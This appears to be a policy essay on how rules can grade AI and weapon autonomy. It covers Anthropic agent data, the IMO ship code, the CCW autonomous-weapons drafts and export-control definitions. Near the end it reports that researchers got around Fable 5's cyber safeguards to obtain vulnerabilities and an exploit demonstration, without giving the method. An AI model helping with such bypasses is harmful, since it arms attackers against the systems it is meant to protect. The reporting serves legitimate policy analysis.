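Time is a poor threshold for a rule, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. One of its models has a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast as normal. If nothing else slowed the agent down, a 45-minute job would take 18 minutes, and a 30-minute limit on unattended work would no longer apply to it. These figures also aren't directly comparable to the much longer tasks that evaluators say AI can complete, because evaluators count the time a human would need.

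Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruptions show that people were sometimes watching, but not that they would have caught a dangerous command.

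Anthropic knows less about agents that other companies build on its models. It had Claude classify almost a million actions by these agents, and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. These figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic also cannot reliably link separate requests into one session, or see whether a person reviews the results later. If the company that runs the model cannot tell how autonomous a customer's agent is, a regulator would need records from the customer.

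Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It suggests asking instead whether humans are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. The company sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but its evidence of approval fatigue supports the advice. However, an inspector can count approvals in a log far more easily than judge whether someone was in a position to intervene, except in clear cases like the forty payments, which were made while everyone was asleep.

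### The objection that autonomy has no degrees

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that regulators are wrong to treat autonomy as a scale. A chatbot produces text and stops. To make an agent, a developer puts the same kind of model in a loop where the model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. On this view, an agent is a different kind of machine from a chatbot, not a chatbot with less supervision. Regulators who grade agents by how little humans are involved will overlook what limits them, such as the tools they can use and the data they can reach.

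The argument works for distinguishing a chatbot from an agent, but not for distinguishing one agent from another. A coding agent that asks for approval before every command and one that never asks can have the same model, loop and tools, yet only the second can amend 3,000 orders without anyone's approval. Osmond and Jego define autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the resulting action. A developer can put that step before every action, some actions or none, so autonomy as they define it comes in degrees.

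They also criticise the EU's AI Act for referring to systems with "varying levels of autonomy". But that phrase is part of the Act's definition of an AI system, and the Act does not set stricter duties as autonomy increases.

Drafters can use a narrower version of the objection. A rule could first use the loop and the tools to define which systems it covers, then grade those systems by what they may do without confirmation. Inspectors can check both criteria in the software and its settings.

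Another difficulty is that a single number has to represent several things. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions on which agents differ, along with how they interact with their environment, learn, pursue goals and stay consistent over time. Autonomy can also vary between the functions of one system, which caused problems for a scale that governments had made for ships.

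### Why the ship code dropped its four degrees

In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began to review which of its treaties would cause problems for autonomous ships. For the review, it defined four degrees of autonomy. A degree one ship has a crew on board and some automated processes. A degree two ship is controlled remotely but still has a crew on board. A degree three ship is controlled remotely and has no crew on board. A degree four ship makes its own decisions.

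These degrees depend on both where the people are and who makes the decisions. A degree three ship that a human steers from shore might automate fewer decisions than a degree one ship whose engines run unsupervised. IMO (2018) therefore called the degrees non-hierarchical and noted that a ship could operate at more than one during a single voyage.

In 2021 IMO still expected a future code to be "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". Cain and Orford (2022) reported in *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* that IMO asked its drafting group the following year whether to amend those degrees. IACS (2026), an association of the societies that inspect and certify ships, reports that IMO had agreed on other working terms, including "modes of operation", by June 2023.

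The code that the IMO adopted in May 2026 requires a ship's owner to describe each mode of operation, including which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which human or software performs each one, and who supervises it and from where. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), still defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of humans "to a varying degree", but it does not use the four degrees or sort ships into any other classes.

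A cargo ship might leave port steered by someone on shore, then navigate by itself across open sea while a crew looks after the engines. The code requires the owner to document both modes and the procedure for switching between them. A single degree of autonomy for the ship would hide this change. The code also requires a "fallback state", a safe condition that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. This resembles the fallback in J3016, but applies to a ship as a whole.

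The code's general approach is to address matters "at the functional level", but it does not explain why it left out the degrees of autonomy. Shahbakhsh (2026) gives the likely reason in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, a commentary for the trade association Shipping Australia. One function can be autonomous while another is under remote control, and the arrangement can change with traffic, weather or connection quality.

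The degrees had also begun to be used in a way the IMO had not intended. Shipowners had to declare a degree for ships in service, and *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, from the insurer West P&I, advised them to put "Not applicable" for most conventional ships. Other scales could have the same problem, because a short label is convenient for forms and contracts even when it gives little information about the system.

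Describing every function takes more work than choosing one of four labels, for owners and for the authorities that assess them. Agreeing on this approach has also taken a long time. In 2022 the IMO planned to have a mandatory code in force by January 2028. The 2026 code is voluntary and covers only cargo ships, and the mandatory version is now due in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

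Some of the code's provisions do not vary with autonomy. Every ship should have a human master with the means to intervene, whatever its mode of operation, and operators should always be ready to take over autonomous functions. The code also takes account of the limits of a person's attention. If a shore centre has approval to control one ship and wants to add a second, the authorities may need to review the approval, even though neither ship has become more autonomous.

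## Draft rules on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, and their recent drafts use both kinds of rule. The drafts use autonomy to define which weapons they cover, but their prohibitions depend mainly on the weapons' effects and targets.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so one state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", which the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between sessions.

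### The December 2025 text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Roughly, identifying a target means working out what an object is, selecting it means choosing to attack it, and engaging it means using force against it. A weapon is still covered if a human has set the parameters of the target, for instance by programming a drone to look for tanks, or if an army can use it just to destroy equipment.

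This scale of autonomy has only one step, because a weapon is either covered or not. For covered weapons, the draft prohibits:

- using any that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict
- using one when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires
- attacking civilians or civilian objects with one

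States must also not make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but they may keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

Most of this is already law for every weapon. A soldier may not attack civilians with a rifle, even with an officer's approval. The second prohibition matters more for autonomous weapons, because an officer who sends a drone to choose among the vehicles in a town may not know what it will hit. But even that prohibition requires no more than existing law does.

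Under the draft, states also "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including through machine learning, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself.

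For example, an army might send a drone to attack only armoured vehicles, within a five-kilometre square, for two hours and with at most four strikes. No one would approve each strike individually, but the commander would know the worst that could happen if the limits held. Outsiders could hardly check such settings during a war. The limits resemble the operational design domain of a self-driving car, which is the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself.

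The draft therefore uses its firmest language for acts that are mostly illegal already. Its limits on autonomy would change more of what armies do, but they are mostly recommendations.

### The dispute over "identify"

The experts debated for two years whether "identify" belonged next to "select" and "engage", as the law professor Aurel Sari recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). They dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it in December. They also disagreed about whether to join the verbs with "and" or "or".

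Each verb joined by "and" adds a condition that a weapon must meet before any of the rules apply. Suppose a drone finds several vehicles on a road but cannot tell military trucks from civilian ones, so a soldier presses a key to confirm what each vehicle is. The drone then chooses which trucks to attack and strikes them. A government could argue that the drone does not "identify, select and engage" by itself, because a human does the identifying. The draft would cover this drone if it applied to weapons that "identify or select" and then engage, or if it left out "identify".

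According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, some delegations tried to narrow the definition in two ways. One was to insist on "and". The other was to limit the meaning of "lethal", which Singapore wanted to cover only weapons designed to kill. Norway objected that the definition would then cover only anti-personnel systems.

When the chair restored "identify", he added the sentence about humans setting a target's parameters so that the extra verb would not narrow the definition. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, some observers found this inadequate. They had a point, because the sentence covers a human who describes the target in advance but not the soldier who confirms each truck during the attack. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, reported that by March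 2026 delegations were nevertheless close to agreeing to keep the verb and were arguing about how to word it.

### How the Harpy and the SPICE-250 find their targets

Sari thinks the dispute wrongly treats identification and selection as single acts that belong entirely to a human or a machine. In NATO's procedure, political guidance first sets which kinds of target staff may consider. Staff then find candidates, gather intelligence on them, check that they are lawful targets and rank them. Just before the attack, someone must confirm that the object in view is the right target. Each stage removes some candidates, and a machine can take over some stages without the others.

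The division of work matters legally because anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari divides this duty into four parts and compares the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for radars, with a weapon aimed at a target that a human has already chosen.

| Part of the duty | Human chooses the target before launch | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information about the target | Human | Weapon |
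| Assess whether the information is reliable | Human | Weapon |
| Decide that such a thing is a lawful target | Human | Human |
| Confirm that this particular object is one | Human | Weapon |

An army can launch a Harpy without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy circles over an area, compares the signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives at a radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy aborts the attack. Humans decide beforehand that such radars are lawful targets, compile the library and set how close a match must be.

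Another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, learns before a strike what certain types of target look like and can then recognise them in its camera images. The division of work is the same, but the machine does more, because appearance is only a substitute for the facts that make something a lawful target. As Sari points out, the law may permit attacks on mobile rocket launchers in general, but someone or something still has to establish that a particular vehicle is a launcher rather than a civilian vehicle.

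He would therefore drop "identify" again and define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets, where selecting includes identifying. A weapon would then still meet the definition if a human made a token contribution to one function. More usefully, he suggests specifying which tasks humans complete before activation and which they leave to the machine. The ship code similarly requires owners to list who or what performs each function. Sari also warns that rules based on today's division of work "will age quickly".

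### The texts of June and September 2026

Sari gave this advice in late August 2026, days before the experts' final session. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the June version then under discussion, in which weapons again had to be able to "identify, select, and engage". That version also required these functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Observers had complained that the December text omitted some of these qualities.

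On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, and kept "identify" in the definition. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes the new definition, and the main changes since May 2025 are:

| Version | What the weapon does without human intervention | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Selects and engages | Selection includes identification |
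| December 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages | Weapons and components are "functionally integrated" |
| June 2026 | Identifies, selects and engages | Only the components are "functionally integrated" |
| September 2026 | Identifies, selects and engages "in a way that results in loss of life" | Weapons and components are "operating together" |

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stressed just before the adoption that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, and that it had rejected proposals based on what a system's makers designed it to do. The Singaporean approach had therefore failed. A Harpy can kill a radar's crew, so the definition would presumably cover it even though its makers designed it to destroy radars.

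This reading also partly closes the gap created by the word "identify". If the drone over the road could recognise military trucks by itself but is set to wait for the soldier, it is still capable of all three functions, so the definition covers it. Only a drone that can't recognise the trucks without the soldier's help falls outside the definition. The drawback is that the definition also covers capable weapons whose operators approve every strike, just as a rule based on capability would cover every competent payment agent.

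The chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets" from a category of targets. A weapon that attacks only a column of six tanks that officers have spotted and chosen has not selected its own targets, but a weapon sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley has. This distinction is clearer than the one between identifying and selecting, but an army could try to stretch it by calling a large, scattered force one formation.

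Sari mainly objects to the phrase "operating together" in the September wording. For example, a weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The station was probably not part of the weapon under the older phrase, "functionally integrated", but it might be under the new one. So might any sensor in a network that helps to find targets. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon. The chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing.

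The consensus was also weaker than it appeared. Türkiye joined it on the understanding that human control does not mean constant direct control and that the text creates no new obligations. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also said that the report understated the group's progress, but that it was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

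### The American directive

The US defence department last revised its own policy, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Like the Geneva text of May 2025, the definition omits "identify". It also doesn't require the weapon to be capable of killing anyone.

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. This definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, while the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do. A drone seems to meet both if it can choose its own targets but the army intends to use it only against targets its operators choose. The Geneva chair's reading avoids this overlap because it disregards the designers'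 purpose.

The difference matters because the directive's requirements depend on how autonomous a weapon is. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases, such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has shot at incoming missiles without an operator's input since 1980. The exemption for supervised systems depends partly on the target, since missiles and aircraft are easier to tell from civilians than people on a street are.

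The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities (text reproduced by the think tank CNAS, 2023), so an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's power grid on its own needs no review under the directive.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty would limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use of all other autonomous weapons. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for similar bans, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

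The second ban combines autonomy with a type of target. Autonomous weapons could not attack enemy soldiers, although a human soldier may lawfully shoot them and an autonomous weapon may lawfully destroy an enemy radar. A working paper that the ICRC (2026) submitted in August would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as warships and air-defence radars. This would exclude a farmhouse, which becomes a lawful target only while troops are using it. A machine would therefore not have to judge how people are using a building, which is much harder than recognising a radar signal.

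The ICRC's legal reasoning is more contentious. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) argues that humans must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. An autonomous weapon chooses its target after activation, so on this view the user must be satisfied when activating it that every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of the operation, will be lawful.

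Sari has three objections. First, the ICRC lets machines perform technical tasks but reserves legal judgements for humans, and verification involves both. A weapon that matches a signal to its library already does part of what the law requires of the attacker. Second, the duty to verify concerns the particular object under attack, and no such object exists yet when the weapon is activated. Third, the ICRC itself holds that attackers must keep checking information during an attack, and only the weapon can do this after activation. Sari concludes that if machines could never perform any legal assessment, every autonomous weapon would be illegal, which the ICRC does not believe.

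The ICRC's strict limits answer some of this. If a navy sends a weapon into a stretch of open sea that contains only enemy warships, the commander can be fairly sure in advance that any ship the weapon hits will be a lawful target. Sari's argument is stronger for a town, where military and civilian vehicles mix and move around after launch. He sees three ways to comply there. The weapon could return control to a human, which would slow it down and defeat much of its purpose. It could assess whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, which current systems cannot do reliably. Or its makers could program it to break off an attack whenever civilians or civilian objects are at risk. The third option needs the least technology, but would make the weapon useless in many of the places where armies want it.

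### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's members began meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to the legal news site Jurist. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Worldwide, it counted 130 states as supporters and about a dozen as opponents.

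The United States and Russia were the most important opponents, as *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on the first day. The US government preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate accepted that humans must control them but wanted each state to decide how. He also said that discussing the matter in any other forum would be counterproductive.

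Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) argues that opponents of a treaty wanted the experts to reach consensus to keep the talks indefinitely inside the CCW, where nothing binding could pass without their agreement. This may explain why Russia accepted the September report.

The bargaining lasted until early on Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, although the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

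The experts now have two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will then decide whether it is binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). If he is right, the next draft will still ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. But the mandate doesn't guarantee this, and either Russia or the United States can block the result.

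### The landmine comparison

States have already banned one simple weapon that acts without a human decision. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty does not ban a mine that a soldier fires by remote control after seeing who is there, so it allows a device such as the American Claymore mine to be used with a hand-held trigger but not with a tripwire.

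Like the ICRC's proposed ban, this rule depends on both autonomy and the target. Mines designed to be set off by vehicles are outside the treaty even though no human fires them. The drafters also avoided the dispute over "identify" and "select" by defining the weapon according to what sets it off. An inspector who finds a tripwire does not have to work out which parts of a decision were automated. In a modern drone, software takes the place of the tripwire, and an operator may be able to switch it on or off between flights.

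The definition has remained workable for almost thirty years, but its clear wording did not stop some governments from leaving the treaty once they thought they needed the weapon. Several European states recently withdrew because of the threat from Russia, as ThePrint noted in its coverage of the Geneva talks.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

In a dispute in early 2026, the US defence department wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in a public statement on 26 February. The department could not use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States, which is a limit on the type of action, or to power fully autonomous weapons, which is a limit on the degree of autonomy.

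The surveillance limit restricts a type of action, because Anthropic would still object to the surveillance if an officer read every file. The weapons limit depends on the degree of autonomy. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and objected only to weapons that select and engage targets without any human involvement.

His reasons suggest that better AI models would weaken his case for the limit on fully autonomous weapons but strengthen his case for the other limit. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might eventually prove vital to national defence. He supported the other limit because he feared that powerful AI could combine scattered, harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

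The department replied that it wanted to do neither, but that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March. The department's position resembles Russia's in Geneva, since both treat existing law as sufficient. But much of the American restraint on autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote and can rewrite without asking Congress.

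## Disputes over definitions on export control lists

An exporter who misreads an export control can face criminal penalties, so bad wording does harm sooner there than in the Geneva talks, where diplomats spent two years on the verb "identify" and no army has to obey the result yet. Officials and exporters have argued over the definitions of hacking tools, image-recognition software and large drones, and in 2026 they argued over two of Anthropic's AI models.

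### Intrusion software

After the Arab Spring, activists showed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. In 2013 the British and French governments persuaded the other Wassenaar states to add "intrusion software" to their shared export control list (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

Under the definition, intrusion software is software that its makers specially designed or altered to hide from monitoring tools or to overcome the protections of a computer or other device that can connect to a network. It must also do at least one of these:

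- extract data from the device, or change data on it
- change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside

Changing a program's execution path means making it depart from the steps its programmers wrote. For example, an attacker might email a malformed document that makes a word processor run commands hidden in the file.

The list controls systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the software itself. Suppose a police force buys a kit for spying on phones. The program that hides on a suspect's phone is intrusion software and can be exported without a licence, but exporting the console that builds the program, plants it and collects the messages requires one.

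The drafters apparently chose this two-step structure so that researchers could still exchange malware samples. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) objected in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that researchers also exchange tools. A researcher who suspects a flaw in a program often proves it by writing an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Some researchers build programs that generate exploits automatically, which helps software makers decide which flaws to repair first. Under the 2013 text, exporting such a program required a licence, even though exporting the exploits it generated did not.

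Bratus and colleagues also cited ordinary software. Microsoft's Detours library changes the execution path of running programs so that engineers can monitor them, find bugs or install security fixes. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself on Windows in a similar way. These examples are weaker because the definition covers only software whose makers meant it to avoid detection or defeat protections, and Detours arguably wasn't made for either purpose. Still, a small company without an export lawyer might have hesitated to ship such a product.

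They proposed controlling *exfiltration* instead, which means secretly sending data out of a computer. Roughly, their definition covers software that transmits data it did not create, unless the data's creator, a user or an administrator has given informed permission. This would miss a program that only erases a disk, but the governments wanted to stop surveillance, which requires getting data out of the computer.

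The American version made the problem worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed a licence requirement for every destination except Canada. It covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities and products for *penetration testing*, in which a company has specialists attack its own network to find weaknesses. Officials would by default refuse a licence for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. An American who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to tell the company how an attacker could use it. Telling a foreign colleague in the same office could have counted as a *deemed export*, the American term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

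The Bureau received almost 300 comments, many of them hostile. Even Privacy International, which had pressed the British government to restrict sales of spyware, complained in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft lacked clear protections for research. The Bureau withdrew it, and the US government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Its negotiators failed to persuade the other 40 members in 2016, but in December 2017 they won three changes:

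- The entry now covers software for "command and control" of intrusion software, which is narrower than software for operating or communicating with it.
- Technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents is exempt.
- Products that only deliver basic updates are exempt.

The definition of intrusion software stayed the same. Hinck pointed out that this left it unclear how the changes would help makers of legitimate tools used for purposes other than disclosure or incident response.

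The Bureau published its new rule, *Information Security Controls* (Federal Register, 2021), in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. It lets companies export these tools to most destinations without a licence, with tighter limits on sales to many governments and to private buyers in countries such as China. An exporter also loses the exemption if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". An American firm can therefore send a penetration-testing tool to a French bank that wants to test its own network, but would need a licence if it knew the bank planned to break into a rival's network.

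The Bureau expected the rule to have little effect on legitimate work. DLA Piper, a law firm, was less optimistic in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), because whether an export qualifies depends so heavily on the facts of each case. But the rule at least takes into account whether the owner of the system agreed, which separates attackers from defenders. The 2013 drafters had defined a technique that both use, and the American rule came more than eight years after their text. Some of that delay was probably avoidable. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, note that the governments had adopted the control without much public discussion, so most of the people who used these techniques every day had their say only afterwards.

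### Software for recognising objects from the air

Drafters can try to avoid such overreach by describing the item in more detail. The Bureau did this in January 2020, when it began to require a licence for certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in images from drones and satellites. Such software could help an army find missile launchers, but similar programs count trees or find tumours in medical scans.

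The entry covers only geospatial software "specially designed" to train a *deep convolutional neural network*, a type of model that detects visual patterns by passing small filters over an image. The software must also have four features, which Aitel quotes in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*. It must have a graphical interface in which an analyst can mark examples of an object, such as a truck, and examples of other things. It must adjust the truck images to a common scale, colour and rotation. It must train the network on both sets of examples. It must then find trucks in new images by matching their "rotational pattern" to that of the example trucks.

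The entry therefore excludes software for tumours, and most hobbyists' software too. But a developer who removes any one of the four features also escapes it, and most of them are easy to do without:

| Feature in the entry | A possible substitute | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface for marking objects | Typed commands, or a separate program for marking | Some convenience |
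| Adjusting examples to a common scale, colour and rotation | Training on each object at many sizes and angles | Some computing time |
| Training a deep convolutional network | Training another type of network | Possibly nothing |
| Matching rotational patterns | A network that learns to recognise the object at any angle | Possibly nothing |

Limiting the definition to convolutional networks became a bigger loophole within months. In October 2020, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which classifies images without relying on convolution. A developer could also avoid the control by selling a general program for training image models and letting the customer supply the satellite pictures.

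Aitel, who founded the security company Immunity, makes the related objection that everything in the entry except the rotational matching is standard practice in machine learning, and that the same code could process medical images or 3-D games without a licence. He thinks that the more uses a technology has, the less controlling one of them achieves, because the technology will spread through the others anyway.

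It is hard to define export controls with a number that leaves no room for interpretation. One proposal is to allow exports of 15-nanometre chips and ban those of 7-nanometre chips, but chipmakers' nanometre labels are now largely marketing names that do not match any one dimension on the chip. For image software, an official could set a limit on accuracy, but the result would depend on which pictures the testers used.

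The drafters could have made the entry harder to escape by listing only features that the software needs for its dangerous use. Software that finds missile launchers has to be trained on pictures of them, but it does not need a graphical interface. The Geneva definition of autonomous weapons is easy to escape for the same reason, because it joins its criteria with "and".

### Missiles and large drones

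The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that has coordinated controls on missile exports since 1987, uses the kind of numbers that Aitel wants. Its strictest class, Category I, includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting these. Category II includes many less capable systems, and members judge those exports case by case.

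The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They took 500 kilograms as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a distance that would matter in a regional war. Officials must also consider whether a missile could fly farther with a lighter payload. A missile that carries 600 kilograms for 280 kilometres might be able to carry 500 kilograms for more than 300, which would put it in Category I.

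Makers have nevertheless designed missiles to fall just below the threshold. Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of one of its ballistic missiles, with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. That is only 7% less range and 4% less payload than a missile exactly at the threshold.

The same numbers covered aircraft that are very different from missiles. The American MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven drone that watches an area for hours, can fire small missiles, and returns to base. It belongs in Category I because it can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly well over 1,000 kilometres. Its predecessor, the Predator, falls outside Category I because it carries about 200 kilograms.

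The US government asked the other members to relax the treatment of slower drones, but changes require consensus, and the members did not reach it. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. This covered the Reaper and the larger Global Hawk surveillance drone, while faster cruise missiles stayed in Category I. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft. The regime has never covered crewed aircraft, although a fighter jet can carry a heavier bomb than many missiles.

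Supporters of these changes argued that a slow, reusable drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon. They also noted that China, which is not a member, was selling armed drones to countries the United States had turned down. Critics feared that other members, including Russia, would reinterpret the limits to suit their own exports.

Both sides had a point. Range and payload measure how far an aircraft can carry a load, but they do not distinguish a missile from a drone that returns. Adding speed helped separate the two. The drafters could have included it in 1987 if they had asked which harmless or less dangerous aircraft might one day exceed the range and payload limits. However, one government added speed on its own, so members now apply the same published numbers differently.

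### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026 was over what counts as exporting two products. The government had identified them by name, so the description of the item was not at issue.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards to stop it helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations that defend computer systems could use it. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

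On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a licence for exporting or transferring either model to any destination or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The term covers foreign organisations and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so it included some of Anthropic's staff in California. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

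The company's engineers met officials almost daily. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

#### The government's reasons

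Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

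Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. It argues that if officials thought foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later, because a suspended model can be restored in two weeks but a stolen exploit cannot be recalled.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed nothing special. In its tests, all eight other models could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This suggests that the Amazon report alone did not justify the order. But Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than nearly all human experts. Officials may have worried more about what a future bypass could reveal than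 about this one.

The order led Anthropic to train a new filter for the product. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

#### The legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the Bureau tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The Bureau does this in an "is informed" letter, which can be private and take effect immediately.

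The provision on military intelligence is an end-use control, but the licence requirement applied to every use and every country. Anthropic would have needed a licence to help a Norwegian student with an essay, just as it would to help a Russian intelligence officer break into a network. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that public information supported the finding of risk, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

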